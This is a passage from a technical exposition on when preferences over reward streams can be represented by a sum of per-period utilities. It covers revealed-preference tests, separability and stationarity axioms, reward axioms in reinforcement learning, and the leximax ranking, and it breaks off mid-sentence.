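- u(r_1) = 1 and u(r_n) = 0.

An increasing function that represents all the preferences exists exactly when the largest possible t is positive. For an unrestricted function, the last two lines are unnecessary, and it is enough to find a u that makes every sum at least 1.

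For Choices 1 and 2 the constraints from the preferences are

0.1 − 0.5 u(5) ≥ t and −0.1 + 0.4 u(5) ≥ t.

The best compromise is u(5) = 2/9, where t is −1/90. Solvers also return a multiplier for each constraint, here 4/9 for Choice 1 and 5/9 for Choice 2. Combining the choices in these proportions shows the conflict. Four copies of Choice 1 and five of Choice 2 put 13 tens, 38 fives and 39 zeros on the chosen side, and 14 tens, 38 fives and 38 zeros on the rejected side, so the rejected side has one more ten and one fewer zero. When a test fails, the multipliers therefore give a proof that anyone can check by counting.

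### A conflict that transitivity cannot detect

Suppose that pay in each of twenty equally weighted months is 4000, 3000 or 0. A person prefers twenty months at 3000 over sixteen months at 4000 and four at 0. They also prefer four months at 4000 and sixteen at 0 over five months at 3000 and fifteen at 0. The four streams are all different, so the preferences do not form a chain, and neither chosen stream is dominated by its alternative.

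Now take one copy of the first comparison and four copies of the second:

| | Months at 4000 | Months at 3000 | Months at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, first comparison | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Chosen, four copies of the second | 16 | 0 | 64 |
| Chosen, total | 16 | 20 | 64 |
| Rejected, first comparison | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Rejected, four copies of the second | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Rejected, total | 16 | 20 | 64 |

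The totals are identical, so no per-period utility function, increasing or not, represents both preferences. With u(4000) = 1 and u(0) = 0, the first preference requires u(3000) > 0.8 and the second requires u(3000) < 0.8.

For lotteries, this is the common-ratio pattern. In the second pair, the chances of winning 3000 and 4000 are 25% and 20%, a quarter of the 100% and 80% in the first pair. Anyone who maximises expected utility must rank both pairs the same way, because quartering both chances of winning also quarters the difference in expected utility and can't change its sign.

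The preferences are easy to understand when the rewards are monthly pay. Four unpaid months may seriously disrupt an otherwise regular income, while one more unpaid month hardly matters to someone who already has fifteen. But with a per-period utility function, an unpaid month lowers total utility by the same amount in either case.

The test detects different kinds of failure. In Choices 1 and 2, transitivity leads to a dominated stream, so the preferences conflict with any increasing ranking of distributions. The common-ratio preferences conflict only with adding per-period utilities. In an experiment by Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), violations of this second kind were small relative to violations of ordering or dominance for the vast majority of subjects.

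### Indifference and ties

Indifference between two streams adds an equation to the linear programme, requiring their values to be equal. In the test with mixes, an indifference counts as two weak preferences, one in each direction, so either stream may go on the chosen side.

Suppose the person who made Choice 1 is also indifferent between ten 5s and a stream of three 10s and seven 0s. The indifference fixes u(5) at 0.3, which Choice 1 rules out. We can also see the conflict by counting the rewards in two copies of Choice 1 and one copy of the indifference, with the ten 5s on the chosen side. The chosen streams contain four 10s, fourteen 5s and twelve 0s in total, and the others contain five 10s, fourteen 5s and eleven 0s. The chosen streams therefore have less total utility whatever the value of u(5), but the person's preferences require them to have at least as much.

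Several indifferences can also force another one. *Inequalities and alternatives* (Border, 2020) gives the linear algebra theorem that if every solution of some equations also satisfies a further equation, then the further equation is a linear combination of the others. Someone indifferent between (1, 3, 6) and (2, 0, 8) must also be indifferent between (0, 6, 4) and (2, 0, 8), because the difference between the second pair is exactly twice the difference between the first.

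Weak preferences make the test more lenient. As Polisson and colleagues state Fishburn's condition, equal mixes are a contradiction only if at least one strict preference has positive weight. Observed choices may reveal only weak preferences, because a person may choose a stream that is merely as good as the alternative. If we know only that someone made the two common-ratio choices, u(3000) = 0.8 explains both as ties. Offering a slightly better alternative can rule out that explanation. If the person still takes the four months at 4000 when the alternative has six months at 3000, u(3000) can be at most 2/3, but the first choice still requires at least 0.8.

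### Choices from a menu

Choosing one stream from a menu expresses a preference for it over each of the others. Suppose the rewards are again 10, 5 and 0, and a person picks (2, 4, 4) from a menu that also contains (5, 0, 5) and (0, 10, 0). Neither alternative dominates the chosen stream, because (5, 0, 5) has more zeros and (0, 10, 0) has no 10s. But an equal mix of the two has upper shares of 0.25 at 10 and 0.75 at 5, compared with 0.2 and 0.6 for (2, 4, 4). The mix dominates (2, 4, 4), so no increasing utility function makes (2, 4, 4) the best option or ties it for best.

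The mix works as a proof even though it is not on the menu and no ten-period stream could contain two and a half 10s. Its value is the average of the values of the two alternatives, so if it is above the value of (2, 4, 4), the value of at least one alternative must be too. Which one depends on u(5). The stream (5, 0, 5) is better than the chosen stream whenever u(5) is below 0.75, and (0, 10, 0) is better whenever u(5) is above 1/3, so at least one is always better.

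This relation is called *mixture dominance*. Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023) use it in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* to shorten lists of options for a person whose utility function is unknown. After they remove every option that another single option dominates, the list can still contain options that nobody who maximises expected utility would choose. Comparing the remaining options with mixes removes more of them. They credit the exact result for outcomes on a single scale to Bawa and colleagues (1985) and to Fishburn, who published *Convex stochastic dominance with continuous distribution functions* in 1974. Their own outcomes have several dimensions, such as the effectiveness and comfort of a medical treatment. For two dimensions, they prove one direction of the result, and only for utility functions that satisfy an additional condition on attitudes to risk.

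Border (1992), in *Revealed preference, stochastic dominance, and the expected utility hypothesis*, extended the idea from one menu to a choice function, which specifies a person's choice from each of many menus. He showed that a choice function either fits expected utility or is "ex ante dominated for some prior", where the prior gives the probability of facing each menu. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the person faces the pair of streams in Choice 1 or the pair in Choice 2. Given the person's choices, a randomly drawn period then brings 10, 5 or 0 with probabilities of 15%, 40% and 45%. The opposite choice from each pair would give probabilities of 15%, 45% and 40%, which dominates the first distribution.

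This shows that the choices are a mistake for someone who cares only about the overall chances of each reward. But the person receives one whole stream, and the pooled distribution combines periods from streams that never occur together. Someone who values steady rewards within a stream can reasonably say that the pooled distribution leaves out what matters to them. The theorem shows what such a person gives up by choosing this way, but it gives no independent reason to care only about the pooled distribution.

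### Choices from a budget

Many experiments ask people to divide a budget instead of choosing from a short list. Each choice then reveals a preference for the chosen division over infinitely many affordable alternatives, too many to put into a linear programme. *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2017) shows that a finite number of these alternatives is enough for the test. In its examples, people divide money between two possible states of the world, which we can read as two periods.

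The procedure first collects zero and every amount that the person chose in any period. It then considers only the affordable streams made up of those amounts. The chosen stream must have at least as high a value as each of these streams, and a strictly higher value than any that would leave money unspent. If an increasing function on the collected amounts satisfies these inequalities, some continuous increasing function on all amounts explains every choice.

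Checking the finite list is enough because we can round down. We give each amount the utility of the largest collected amount that does not exceed it. Rounding down an affordable stream gives another affordable stream, which is on the finite list and has the same value, so no affordable stream can have a higher value than the chosen one. The rounded function has flat stretches and jumps, and the rest of the proof replaces it with one that is continuous and strictly increasing. The journal version, *Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty* (2020), calls the method GRID, for Generalized Restriction of Infinite Domains.

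In the paper's main example, a person chooses (2, 4), (6, 1) and (4, 3) from three budgets. The amounts in these choices, together with 0, are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The first budget allows 18 other combinations of these amounts, but only (1, 6) and (3, 1) matter, because each of the rest pays no more in either period than one of those two. The other two budgets also give two inequalities each. With equal weights, utilities of 0, 1, 4, 6, 8 and 9 for the six amounts, respectively, satisfy all six inequalities.

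A single budget choice can fail the test. Suppose a unit of reward costs 1 in the first period and 2 in the second, and a person spends 5 on the stream (1, 2). They could have bought the same distribution of rewards for 4 by choosing (2, 1). If the time weights are unknown, this choice suggests only that the second period counts for more. A contradiction would require another choice that favours the first period when rewards in that period cost more.

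Polisson and colleagues search over the unknown weights. Once the weights are fixed, the test is linear, so with two periods, trying every weight to two decimal places takes at most 99 linear programmes. The same approach works for discounting. When the data show how people divide money between an earlier and a later date, the test is run at many values of the discount factor and of a second parameter for present bias, an extra preference for money received today.

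These tests are stricter than the classic test for consistent choice. In *New developments in revealed preference theory*, Echenique (2019) states Afriat's theorem, which says that some utility function on whole streams explains a person's budget choices exactly when those choices satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). GARP forbids cycles in which the person chose each stream when the next was affordable, and the last when the first was affordable, with at least one of these choices passing over a strictly cheaper stream. Giving equal weight to each comparison in such a cycle makes the chosen and rejected mixes identical, so Fishburn's condition rules out every cycle that GARP does. It also rules out conflicts that don't involve a cycle.

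Economists often also require u to be concave, so that each extra unit of reward adds less utility than the one before. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2014), in *Asset Demand Based Tests of Expected Utility Maximization*, derive a test for this case that uses only the amounts, prices and weights. At the best affordable stream, the extra utility from a little more reward in a period is proportional to that period's price divided by its weight. Concavity makes this extra utility smaller when the amount is larger, which restricts how prices and amounts can vary together across budgets.

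Suppose a person buys (5, 1) at prices of 1 and 2, and (4, 2) at prices of 1 and 3, with equal weights. Let A and B be the extra utility per unit of money in the two situations. The extra utility per unit of reward is A at 5 and 2A at 1 in the first situation, and B at 4 and 3B at 2 in the second. Concavity requires A ≤ B, because 5 is more than 4, and 3B ≤ 2A, because 2 is more than 1. No positive A and B satisfy both. But if u need not be concave, these choices pass the finite test, for example with utilities of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 5.5 for the amounts 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5. So choices can rule out a concave u without ruling out per-period utility in general.

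Exact tests also reject choices that contain only small mistakes. Polisson and colleagues therefore measure failures with Afriat's efficiency index, the common factor by which every budget must be shrunk for the choices to pass. The index is 1 for an exact pass. For the person who spent 5 on (1, 2), it is 0.8, because the reversed stream would have cost 4.

### What passing a finite test establishes

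As with a single preference, functions that fit the same set of preferences can predict different next choices. To check whether the data determine a new comparison, Polisson and colleagues add the predicted preference to the list and rerun the test, then do the same with the opposite preference. If only one version passes, the data determine the prediction. Choice 1 alone implies that u(5) is below 0.2, so the person prefers three 10s and seven 0s to ten 5s. It doesn't determine whether they prefer one 10 and nine 0s to ten 5s, because u(5) could be above or below 0.1.

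A pass is more informative when the person could easily have failed. The pairs in Choices 1 and 2 allow four combinations of answers, and an increasing u exists for three of them, so someone answering by coin toss would pass 75% of the time. More questions make the test much harder to pass by luck. With three rewards, suppose that each of k comparisons has its own dividing value of u(5) between 0 and 1. These values split the range into k + 1 intervals, each with its own pattern of answers, so only k + 1 of the 2^k possible patterns pass. For ten comparisons, that is 11 out of 1,024, or about 1%. Additional reward levels make u more flexible, so more patterns generally pass.

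A person who passes the test may not actually add up utilities, because a different rule can give the same answers to the questions asked. For example, each of the common-ratio preferences passes when tested alone, and the conflict appears only when both questions are asked.

Some conflicts can't be detected by testing any finite number of preferences. Suppose that for every number of periods N, a person prefers one 10 and N − 1 zeros to N fives. With equal weights and u scaled so that u(0) = 0 and u(10) = 1, each of these preferences requires u(5) < 1/N. A small enough positive u(5) satisfies any finite number of them, but all of them together require u(5) to be no higher than u(0), which is impossible if u is increasing.

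## Axioms that guarantee a per-period utility function for a whole ranking

A complete ranking usually contains infinitely many comparisons, so instead of testing each one, economists state general conditions, called axioms, and prove that every ranking that satisfies them has a representation of a certain form. The first axioms ensure that each stream can be assigned a number. Further axioms ensure that this number can be written as a sum over periods, and others ensure that the same function u applies in every period.

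### A number for every stream

The economist Gerard Debreu proved in 1954 that three axioms give every stream a number when rewards vary continuously, as amounts of money do. Completeness requires that the person can compare any two streams. Transitivity requires that someone who finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, also finds x at least as good as z. Continuity requires a strict preference to survive small enough changes in the rewards. (Rankings that violate continuity, such as the leximax ranking, need separate treatment.)

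The proof is short if more money is always better. For any stream x, we look for an amount c such that the person is indifferent between x and receiving c in every period. An amount is high enough if receiving it in every period is at least as good as x, and low enough if receiving it in every period is at most as good as x. Continuity implies that the set of high-enough amounts and the set of low-enough amounts each include their endpoint, and completeness implies that every amount belongs to at least one of them. Two such sets can cover an unbroken interval only if they overlap, so some amount c belongs to both, and this c is the stream's number V(x).

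These axioms hardly restrict V. A person who judges a stream only by its worst reward satisfies all three, but no sum of per-period utilities can represent their ranking. They are indifferent between (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), so a reward of 10 would have to add the same utility as a reward of 0 in each period. The sum would then rank (10, 10) equal to (0, 0), but this person prefers (10, 10). Only the order of V's values is meaningful, because cubing every value leaves the ranking unchanged.

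### Separability and a sum over periods

Suppose that a person prefers (5, 5, 0) to (10, 0, 0), but prefers (10, 0, 10) to (5, 5, 10). With nothing to come in the third period, they want some income in each of the first two. With 10 to come, they would rather have the other 10 at once. Even if each period t has its own function u_t, a sum that represents both preferences must satisfy

u₁(5) + u₂(5) + u₃(0) > u₁(10) + u₂(0) + u₃(0),

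u₁(10) + u₂(0) + u₃(10) > u₁(5) + u₂(5) + u₃(10).

The third term is the same on both sides of each line, so it cancels. The first line then requires u₁(5) + u₂(5) to be larger than u₁(10) + u₂(0), and the second requires it to be smaller. No choice of functions and weights can satisfy both. Separability excludes such pairs of preferences, so every ranking that a sum represents must satisfy it.

Debreu proved in 1960 that separability is also sufficient if the ranking satisfies the first three axioms and at least three periods matter. A period matters if changing its reward alone can change a stream's place in the ranking. Under these conditions, there are functions u_t such that V(x) = Σ u_t(x_t) represents the ranking.

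Separability must hold for groups of periods as well as for single ones. For example, a person might value a three-period stream by adding up its rewards and then adding the smallest reward again, as a bonus for steadiness. This person prefers more in any one period whatever the other rewards are, so each single period is separable. But the person prefers (9, 0, 0) to (4, 4, 0), with values of 9 and 8, and (4, 4, 4) to (9, 0, 4), with values of 16 and 13. Changing the shared third reward from 0 to 4 reverses the ranking of the rewards in the first two periods.

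With only two periods, separability is too weak to exclude the steadiness bonus. The person is then indifferent between (0, 4) and (1, 2), which are both worth 4, and between (1, 8) and (3, 4), which are both worth 10. If a sum represented the ranking, adding the two equations and cancelling the common terms would give

u₁(0) + u₂(8) = u₁(3) + u₂(2).

But (0, 8) is worth 8 and (3, 2) is worth 7. For two periods, the theorem therefore also needs the Thomsen condition, which requires the third indifference whenever the first two hold. With three or more periods, separability already implies the Thomsen condition.

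If rewards flow continuously, there are always enough periods, because we can cut any interval into three. *Discounting Models for Outcomes over Continuous Time* (Harvey and Østerdal, 2011) uses this to derive the value of a stream as ∫ a(t)v(x(t)) dt, where a(t) is the weight of time t and v scores the reward x(t). Its separability axiom requires that if two streams agree during some interval, changing both in the same way there does not change how they rank.

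Debreu's theorem also assumes that every combination of rewards across periods is possible, but how much someone can use a durable good next year may depend on how much they use it now. Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, prove a similar theorem for cases where only some combinations are possible, provided that the set of possible combinations has no gaps of certain kinds.

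Their theorem also shows how two separability conditions that seem mild can combine into a strong one. Suppose a person receives a basket of goods each period. Their preferences over each period's basket do not depend on the other periods, and their preferences over the stream of each good do not depend on the other goods. If more of each good is better and the ranking is continuous, the value of the whole stream is a sum with a separate term for every good in every period. The rate at which the person would trade butter today for jam tomorrow then cannot depend on whether they have bread today. Mongin and Pivato observe that one can read such a result as a characterisation of additive rankings or as an impossibility theorem, depending on whether one accepts the additive form.

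### When separability is not enough

Debreu's theorem requires rewards that vary continuously. If there are only finitely many possible rewards, a ranking can be complete, transitive and separable even though no sum of per-period utilities represents it, even with five periods.

Let each of five days be good or bad, which gives 32 possible streams. Score a good day 1, 2, 5, 6 or 10, depending on whether it is the first, second, third, fourth or fifth day, and rank the streams by their total scores. Some streams tie. After we remove the good days that two tied streams share, only four pairs remain, and the person breaks these ties as follows:

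| Good days in the preferred stream | Good days in the other stream | Score of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 and 5 | 11 |
| 2 and 5 | 1, 3 and 4 | 12 |

The resulting ranking is separable, because the person ignores the days on which the streams agree, both when comparing scores and when breaking ties. It is also transitive. Two tied streams always differ on day 4, so three streams can never all tie, and the tie-breaks cannot form a cycle.

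But no sum of per-period utilities can represent all four preferences. Together, the preferred streams in the table have a good day 1 twice, day 2 once, day 3 twice, day 4 twice and day 5 once. The other streams have the same good days the same number of times, so the two sides have equal totals under any sum, as in the common-ratio example.

Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found the first counterexample of this kind in 1959, for rankings of events by how likely they are. In 1964 the logician Dana Scott gave an exact condition for finite sets. If the left-hand and right-hand streams in a list of comparisons contain the same rewards in the same periods equally often, the person must not find the left-hand stream at least as good in every comparison and strictly better in some. This resembles the previous section's test with equal mixes, but it tracks when each reward comes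 because every period may have its own function.

When rewards vary continuously, we can adjust the amounts until the person is exactly indifferent. By chaining such indifferences, we can reduce every longer conflict to a violation of separability, so separability is enough to guarantee a per-period utility function.

### Measuring utility by matching trade-offs

The same adjustments make it possible to measure the functions u_t. Suppose that a person is indifferent between the streams on each of these lines:

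- (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0)
- (4, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0)
- (9, 0, 0) and (4, 1, 0)

In each line, a higher reward in the first period exactly makes up for getting 0 instead of 1 in the second. The first-period increases from 0 to 1, from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 9 are therefore worth the same. If we set u₁(0) = 0 and u₁(1) = 1, then u₁(4) = 2 and u₁(9) = 3. Using a smaller reward than 1 in the second period gives a finer scale, and continuity determines u₁ at the remaining rewards. The third reward does not matter as long as both streams share it.

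Harvey and Østerdal call two pairs of rewards tradeoff pairs when a person is just willing to accept the lower reward of one pair to get the higher reward of the other. If the pair of a low and a middle reward and the pair of that middle reward and a high one are both tradeoff pairs with the same third pair, then the middle reward is halfway between the low and high ones in utility, as 4 is between 1 and 9 here.

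Once these comparisons have fixed the spacing, we can still multiply all the functions u_t by the same positive number and add a different constant to each, but no other change gives a sum that represents the same ranking. The functions are unique in this way only if we represent the ranking by a sum. The product of the numbers e^{u_t(x_t)} also represents the ranking, since it equals e raised to the power of the sum, but with the product the steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 4 no longer have equal size.

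### The same function in every period

So far the functions for different periods may be unrelated, so someone could prefer 10 to 5 in one period and 5 to 10 in the next. If the person is indifferent to swapping rewards between any two periods, then

u₁(a) + u₂(b) = u₁(b) + u₂(a)

for all rewards a and b. The difference u₁(a) − u₂(a) is therefore the same for every a. Since constants do not affect the ranking, one function u with equal weights represents it.

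For unequal weights, a suitable axiom is that a reward halfway between two others in one period is also halfway between them in every other period. Each u_t is then a positive multiple w_t of the same u, plus a constant. Trade-offs between periods determine the weights. If the person in the example is also indifferent between (4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 9), then 2w₁ = 3w₃, so the third period has two thirds of the weight of the first. The function u is unique up to a positive affine transformation, and the weights are unique up to a common positive factor. No u represents this ranking with equal weights, even though the ranking satisfies every axiom for a weighted sum.

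Geometric weights follow from *stationarity*, which Tjalling Koopmans introduced in his 1960 theory of endless streams. Under this axiom, if two streams start with the same reward, dropping that reward and moving the remaining rewards one period earlier does not change the streams' ranking. In symbols, (c, x₁, x₂, …) is at least as good as (c, y₁, y₂, …) exactly when (x₁, x₂, …) is at least as good as (y₁, y₂, …).

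Stationarity leads to discounting when a ranking has a value of the form Σ u_t(x_t). If two streams share their first reward, the functions u₂, u₃ and so on determine how they rank. Stationarity requires u₁, u₂ and so on to give the same ranking when the first reward is dropped and the later rewards move one period earlier. By uniqueness, each u_{t+1} is the same positive multiple δ of u_t, plus a constant. The weights on u₁ in successive periods are then 1, δ, δ² and so on. For endless streams, δ must be below 1, because otherwise the sum for a constant stream would usually not converge.

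Mongin and Pivato adapt Koopmans's axioms to finite streams. Stationarity can then be stated as requiring that two streams with the same first reward keep their ranking when that reward moves to the last period and the others move one period earlier. This again gives geometric weights, but it does not imply impatience, since someone with δ = 1.1 satisfies it and gives later periods more weight.

Under stationarity, delaying two streams equally never changes their ranking. *One-Switch Discount Functions* (Anchugina, 2017) studies a weaker axiom, due to Bell, under which the ranking may reverse at most once as the delay grows. For example, if the weight of period t, counting from 0, is the average of 0.9^t and 0.5^t, the first three weights are 1, 0.7 and 0.53. A reward with utility 3 now then beats one with utility 4 a period later, since 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. If both are delayed by one period, the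 later reward wins by 2.12 to 2.1, and it also wins at all longer delays.

Bell argued that only sums of exponentials like this one meet the weaker axiom. Anchugina proves that weights of the form (1 + ct)e^{−rt}, with r positive and c between 0 and r, meet it too. When c is positive, these weights imply the opposite pattern, in which people become less willing to wait as both rewards move further away. The axiom restricts the weights but not u.

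### Adding up momentary experience

The ranking need not come from choices. Harvey and Østerdal note that it can instead compare the well-being that different streams produce. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the decision theorists Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin (1997) proved a theorem for this case in *Back to Bentham?*. They start from a record of how good or bad each moment of an episode feels, on a scale with a neutral point, and from a ranking of whole episodes. Their theorem has three conditions:

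- Adding a neutral stretch to an episode does not change its overall value.
- Making moments better never lowers the overall value.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part of higher overall value raises the value of the whole.

The conditions hold exactly when there is a non-decreasing function v, with v(0) = 0 at the neutral point, such that the integral of v(momentary feeling) over time ranks the episodes. Here momentary feeling is the reward and v is the per-period utility function. v may be flat in places because the second condition does not require an improvement in feeling to raise an episode's value.

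The first condition rules out discounting. With discounting, adding a neutral hour before a pleasant one would reduce the value of the pleasant hour, but the condition requires that it make no difference. The theorem therefore gives every moment equal weight, so pain at a constant level is twice as bad if it lasts twice as long.

This is a standard for evaluating experience, and people can reject it without being confused about their own feelings. For example, someone who cares especially about how an episode ends will think that adding a neutral hour to the end of a holiday changes its value if the holiday would otherwise have ended on its best day. Whether people actually judge experiences this way is an empirical question.

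### Lotteries over streams

A sum of per-period utilities can also be derived from preferences over lotteries on streams. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each stream has a utility U, but the axioms alone do not guarantee that U is such a sum.

Two lotteries show what is missing. In each, a fair coin decides which two-period stream the person receives:

| | Heads | Tails |
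|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | (10, 10) | (0, 0) |
| Lottery B | (10, 0) | (0, 10) |

Both lotteries give an even chance of 10 or 0 in each of two periods, and they differ only in how the two rewards are correlated. If U is a sum of per-period utilities u with weights w₁ and w₂, both have expected utility ½(w₁ + w₂)[u(10) + u(0)], so the person must be indifferent between them.

Many people would have a reason to prefer B, because it guarantees one payment of 10 while A might pay nothing. For example, someone with U(x) = √(x₁ + x₂) gives A an expected utility of about 2.24 and B about 3.16. This person's preferences satisfy all four axioms. With equal weights, u(r) = r represents their ranking of streams received for sure, but no per-period utility function represents their ranking of lotteries.

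To get a sum, we add the axiom that the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same chances of each reward in each period. For two periods, this makes an even chance of (a, b) or (0, 0) exactly as good as an even chance of (a, 0) or (0, b). Set U(0, 0) = 0, and equating the expected utilities gives

U(a, b) = U(a, 0) + U(0, b).

The first term on the right depends only on the first reward and the second only on the second, so U is a sum. If the person also ranks lotteries over a single period's reward the same way in both periods, the two terms are multiples of one function u, up to added constants.

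Because probabilities vary continuously even when rewards do not, this argument works with two periods and finitely many rewards, where separability was not enough. But it requires the new axiom. The lotteries that the axiom compares offer identical prospects in each period, so someone who cares about the periods only one at a time has no reason to reject it. Caring about the shape of a whole life or career is an obvious reason to reject it, and doing so is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

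### Rewards for the steps of a decision process

In reinforcement learning, an outcome is a history of single steps, called transitions, such as taking an action in one state and arriving in another. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that Debreu's approach does not apply directly to these histories, because it requires that any combination of entries be possible. Some combinations of transitions are impossible. For example, a step that ends in one room cannot come just before a step that starts in another. Theorists therefore start with lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and add a condition on how earlier steps affect the value of later ones.

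Let t now stand for a transition, h for the history that follows it, and u(h) for the utility of that whole history, with zero for the empty history. These are the conditions and the forms of utility that they give:

| Added condition | Utility of t followed by h |
|---|---|
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), where m(t) is positive |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 |
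| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | potential of the final state − potential of the initial state |

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's memorylessness axiom requires that putting the same past t in front of two lotteries over futures never changes their ranking. If u is the utility function, u(t, f) and u(f) must therefore rank lotteries over futures f the same way. Since von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation, u(t, f) = m(t)u(f) + r(t) for some numbers m(t) > 0 and r(t).

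The multiplier allows for aversion to correlation. Suppose that a step that pays 10 has r = 1 and m = 0.5, while a step that pays 0 has r = 0 and m = 1. Then (10, 10) has utility 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, the streams (10, 0) and (0, 10) each have utility 1, and (0, 0) has utility 0. Lottery A is worth 0.75 and lottery B is worth 1, so this person prefers B. Past payments never reverse the person's ranking of futures, but each payment of 10 halves the weight on later rewards.

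Multipliers can also make two worse choices yield more in total than two better ones. For example, suppose an agent chooses a route to a junction and then an exit. The better route has reward 2 and multiplier 0.5, and the worse has reward 1 and multiplier 1. The exits are worth 10 and 8. Taking the better route and the better exit gives 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, while taking the worse of each gives 1 + 1 × 8 = 9. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's additivity axiom rules this out. It requires that changing the past leave the ranking of two lotteries unchanged even when that past occurs in only one branch of each, which forces every multiplier to be 1.

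Path-obliviousness is an even stronger axiom, suited to goals where only the result matters, as in chess but not in figure skating. Under this axiom, every way of getting from one state to another has the same utility.

The fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues, temporal γ-indifference, builds the discount into the lotteries. For any two lotteries A and B over histories, the agent must be indifferent between

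- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise;
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise.

If γ(t) = 1, this is a coin flip that decides which of A and B comes after t and which comes at once, and the agent does not care which one the step delays. For γ(t) = 0.5 the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. In general, equating the expected utilities and rearranging gives

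u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B),

where t·A means t followed by A. The left side therefore has the same value for every A. Call that value r(t), and the result is u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). The rewards are unique up to a positive factor. No constant is free, because the empty history has utility zero.

Bowling and colleagues also prove that their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may be any non-negative number, and to additivity if γ(t) must be 1. An agent that wants to take different actions in two successive states violates all three axioms. After taking either action it prefers the other, so its ranking of what comes next reverses depending on which action it just took.

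Sources disagree on whether the discount may exceed 1. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, ranks prospects, each a starting state paired with a policy to follow from there. He adds three axioms to the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They require that preferences ignore what a policy would do in situations that never arise, that plans made before an action agree with preferences after it, and that the effect of the distant future fades. The utility of a prospect is then the reward for the first step plus a positive discount times the expected utility of the rest, and the discount can depend on the state and the action.

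Earlier theorems by Meyer and by Epstein limit the discount to at most 1. They assume that every conceivable sequence of steps has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. If a step had a discount above 1, repeatedly adding it to the front of some sequence would multiply that sequence's utility without limit. Pitis replies that many such sequences can never happen. A chess program, for example, doesn't need to evaluate a game in which it plays the same opening move forever. His own axioms allow a discount above 1 at some steps, as long as the future is still discounted in the long run.

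Pitis also gives an example of preferences that no fixed discount factor below 1 can represent. An agent walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, and can jump down but not climb back up. Staying on the low path has utility 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that fit the best policy and some other routes imply a utility of −20 for staying on the middle path and −30 for staying on the high one, which wrongly ranks the middle path above the high one. For any fixed discount factor below 1, there are still rewards that make the agent's best policy optimal and give it the correct utility, so the errors appear only in comparisons between inferior policies.

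All these theorems assign a reward r(t) to each transition rather than transforming rewards that are already given, so two transitions that both pay 10 can have different values of r(t). A per-period utility function must give both the same value, and its time weights cannot depend on the rewards received. The person whose future counts for half after every payment of 10 satisfies all five of Bowling and colleagues' axioms, with γ = 0.5 after a 10 and γ = 1 after a 0, but no per-period utility function with fixed weights represents this person's ranking of lotteries.

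### Preferences that depend on the past

When the past affects later preferences, we can sometimes recover a simple structure by including part of the past in the present state. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) works out how much of the past the state must include. Two histories count as the same if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them under every shared plan for the future, and this indifference persists after every shared next step. Under Haskell's axioms, grouping histories this way gives the smallest memory that lets the person evaluate plans recursively, from the last period backward.

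For someone with utility √(total), the rule merges all histories with the same total so far. A payment p then adds √(s + p) − √s to utility, where s is the total before the payment. Utility is again a sum over periods, but the same payment adds less when s is larger, so the amount added is not a function of the payment alone. In other cases, utility may not be a sum at all. Haskell's recursion allows present consumption and the value of the future to be combined in ways other than addition.

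*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares such ways of describing goals to languages. Rewards are the expressions, and the preferences they induce are the meanings. Two utility functions that differ only by a positive affine transformation have the same meaning. The theorems above show which preferences a given language can express.

A more expressive way to specify goals can be harder to use. Abel and Ho list lexicographic goals, which give one aim absolute priority over another, as more expressive than rewards that depend only on the latest step. But they also list these goals as lacking support for dynamic programming, the standard method for finding a good policy by breaking a long problem into single steps.

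## Rankings that no real-valued per-period utility can represent

The *leximax ranking* satisfies every condition for an order-indifferent sum over periods except continuity. It places the stream in which the best reward occurs more often higher. If the best reward occurs equally often in both streams, the ranking depends on how often the next-best reward occurs, and so on. Someone who ranks careers this way first compares the number of extraordinary years, and considers the good years only if those numbers are equal.

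Suppose each stream has ten equally weighted periods with rewards of 10, 5 or 0, and (2, 2, 6) means two periods at 10, two at 5 and six at 0. Leximax ranks (2, 2, 6) above (1, 7, 2) because it has more 10s, and ranks (1, 7, 2) above (1, 6, 3) because they have equally many 10s but the first has more 5s. Whether a per-period utility function can represent the whole ranking depends on which streams or lotteries the person has to compare.

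### Each horizon has its own function

Let T be the number of periods, and label the n rewards r_1 to r_n from best to worst. The function

u(r_k) = (T + 1)^(n−k)

represents leximax for streams of that length. With ten periods and three rewards, the utilities are 121, 11 and 1. The three streams above then have totals of 270, 200 and 190.

Suppose a stream contains r_k exactly c_k times. Its total is Σ c_k (T + 1)^(n−k). Each count c_k is between 0 and T, so this total is the number whose digits in base T + 1 are c_1, c_2, …, c_n. The larger of two such numbers has the larger digit at the first place where they differ. Leximax compares the counts in the same way, so the totals rank streams as leximax does.

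The algebra gives the size of the lead. If the counts first differ at r_j, the preferred stream gains at least (T + 1)^(n−j) there. At the lower rewards it can lose at most

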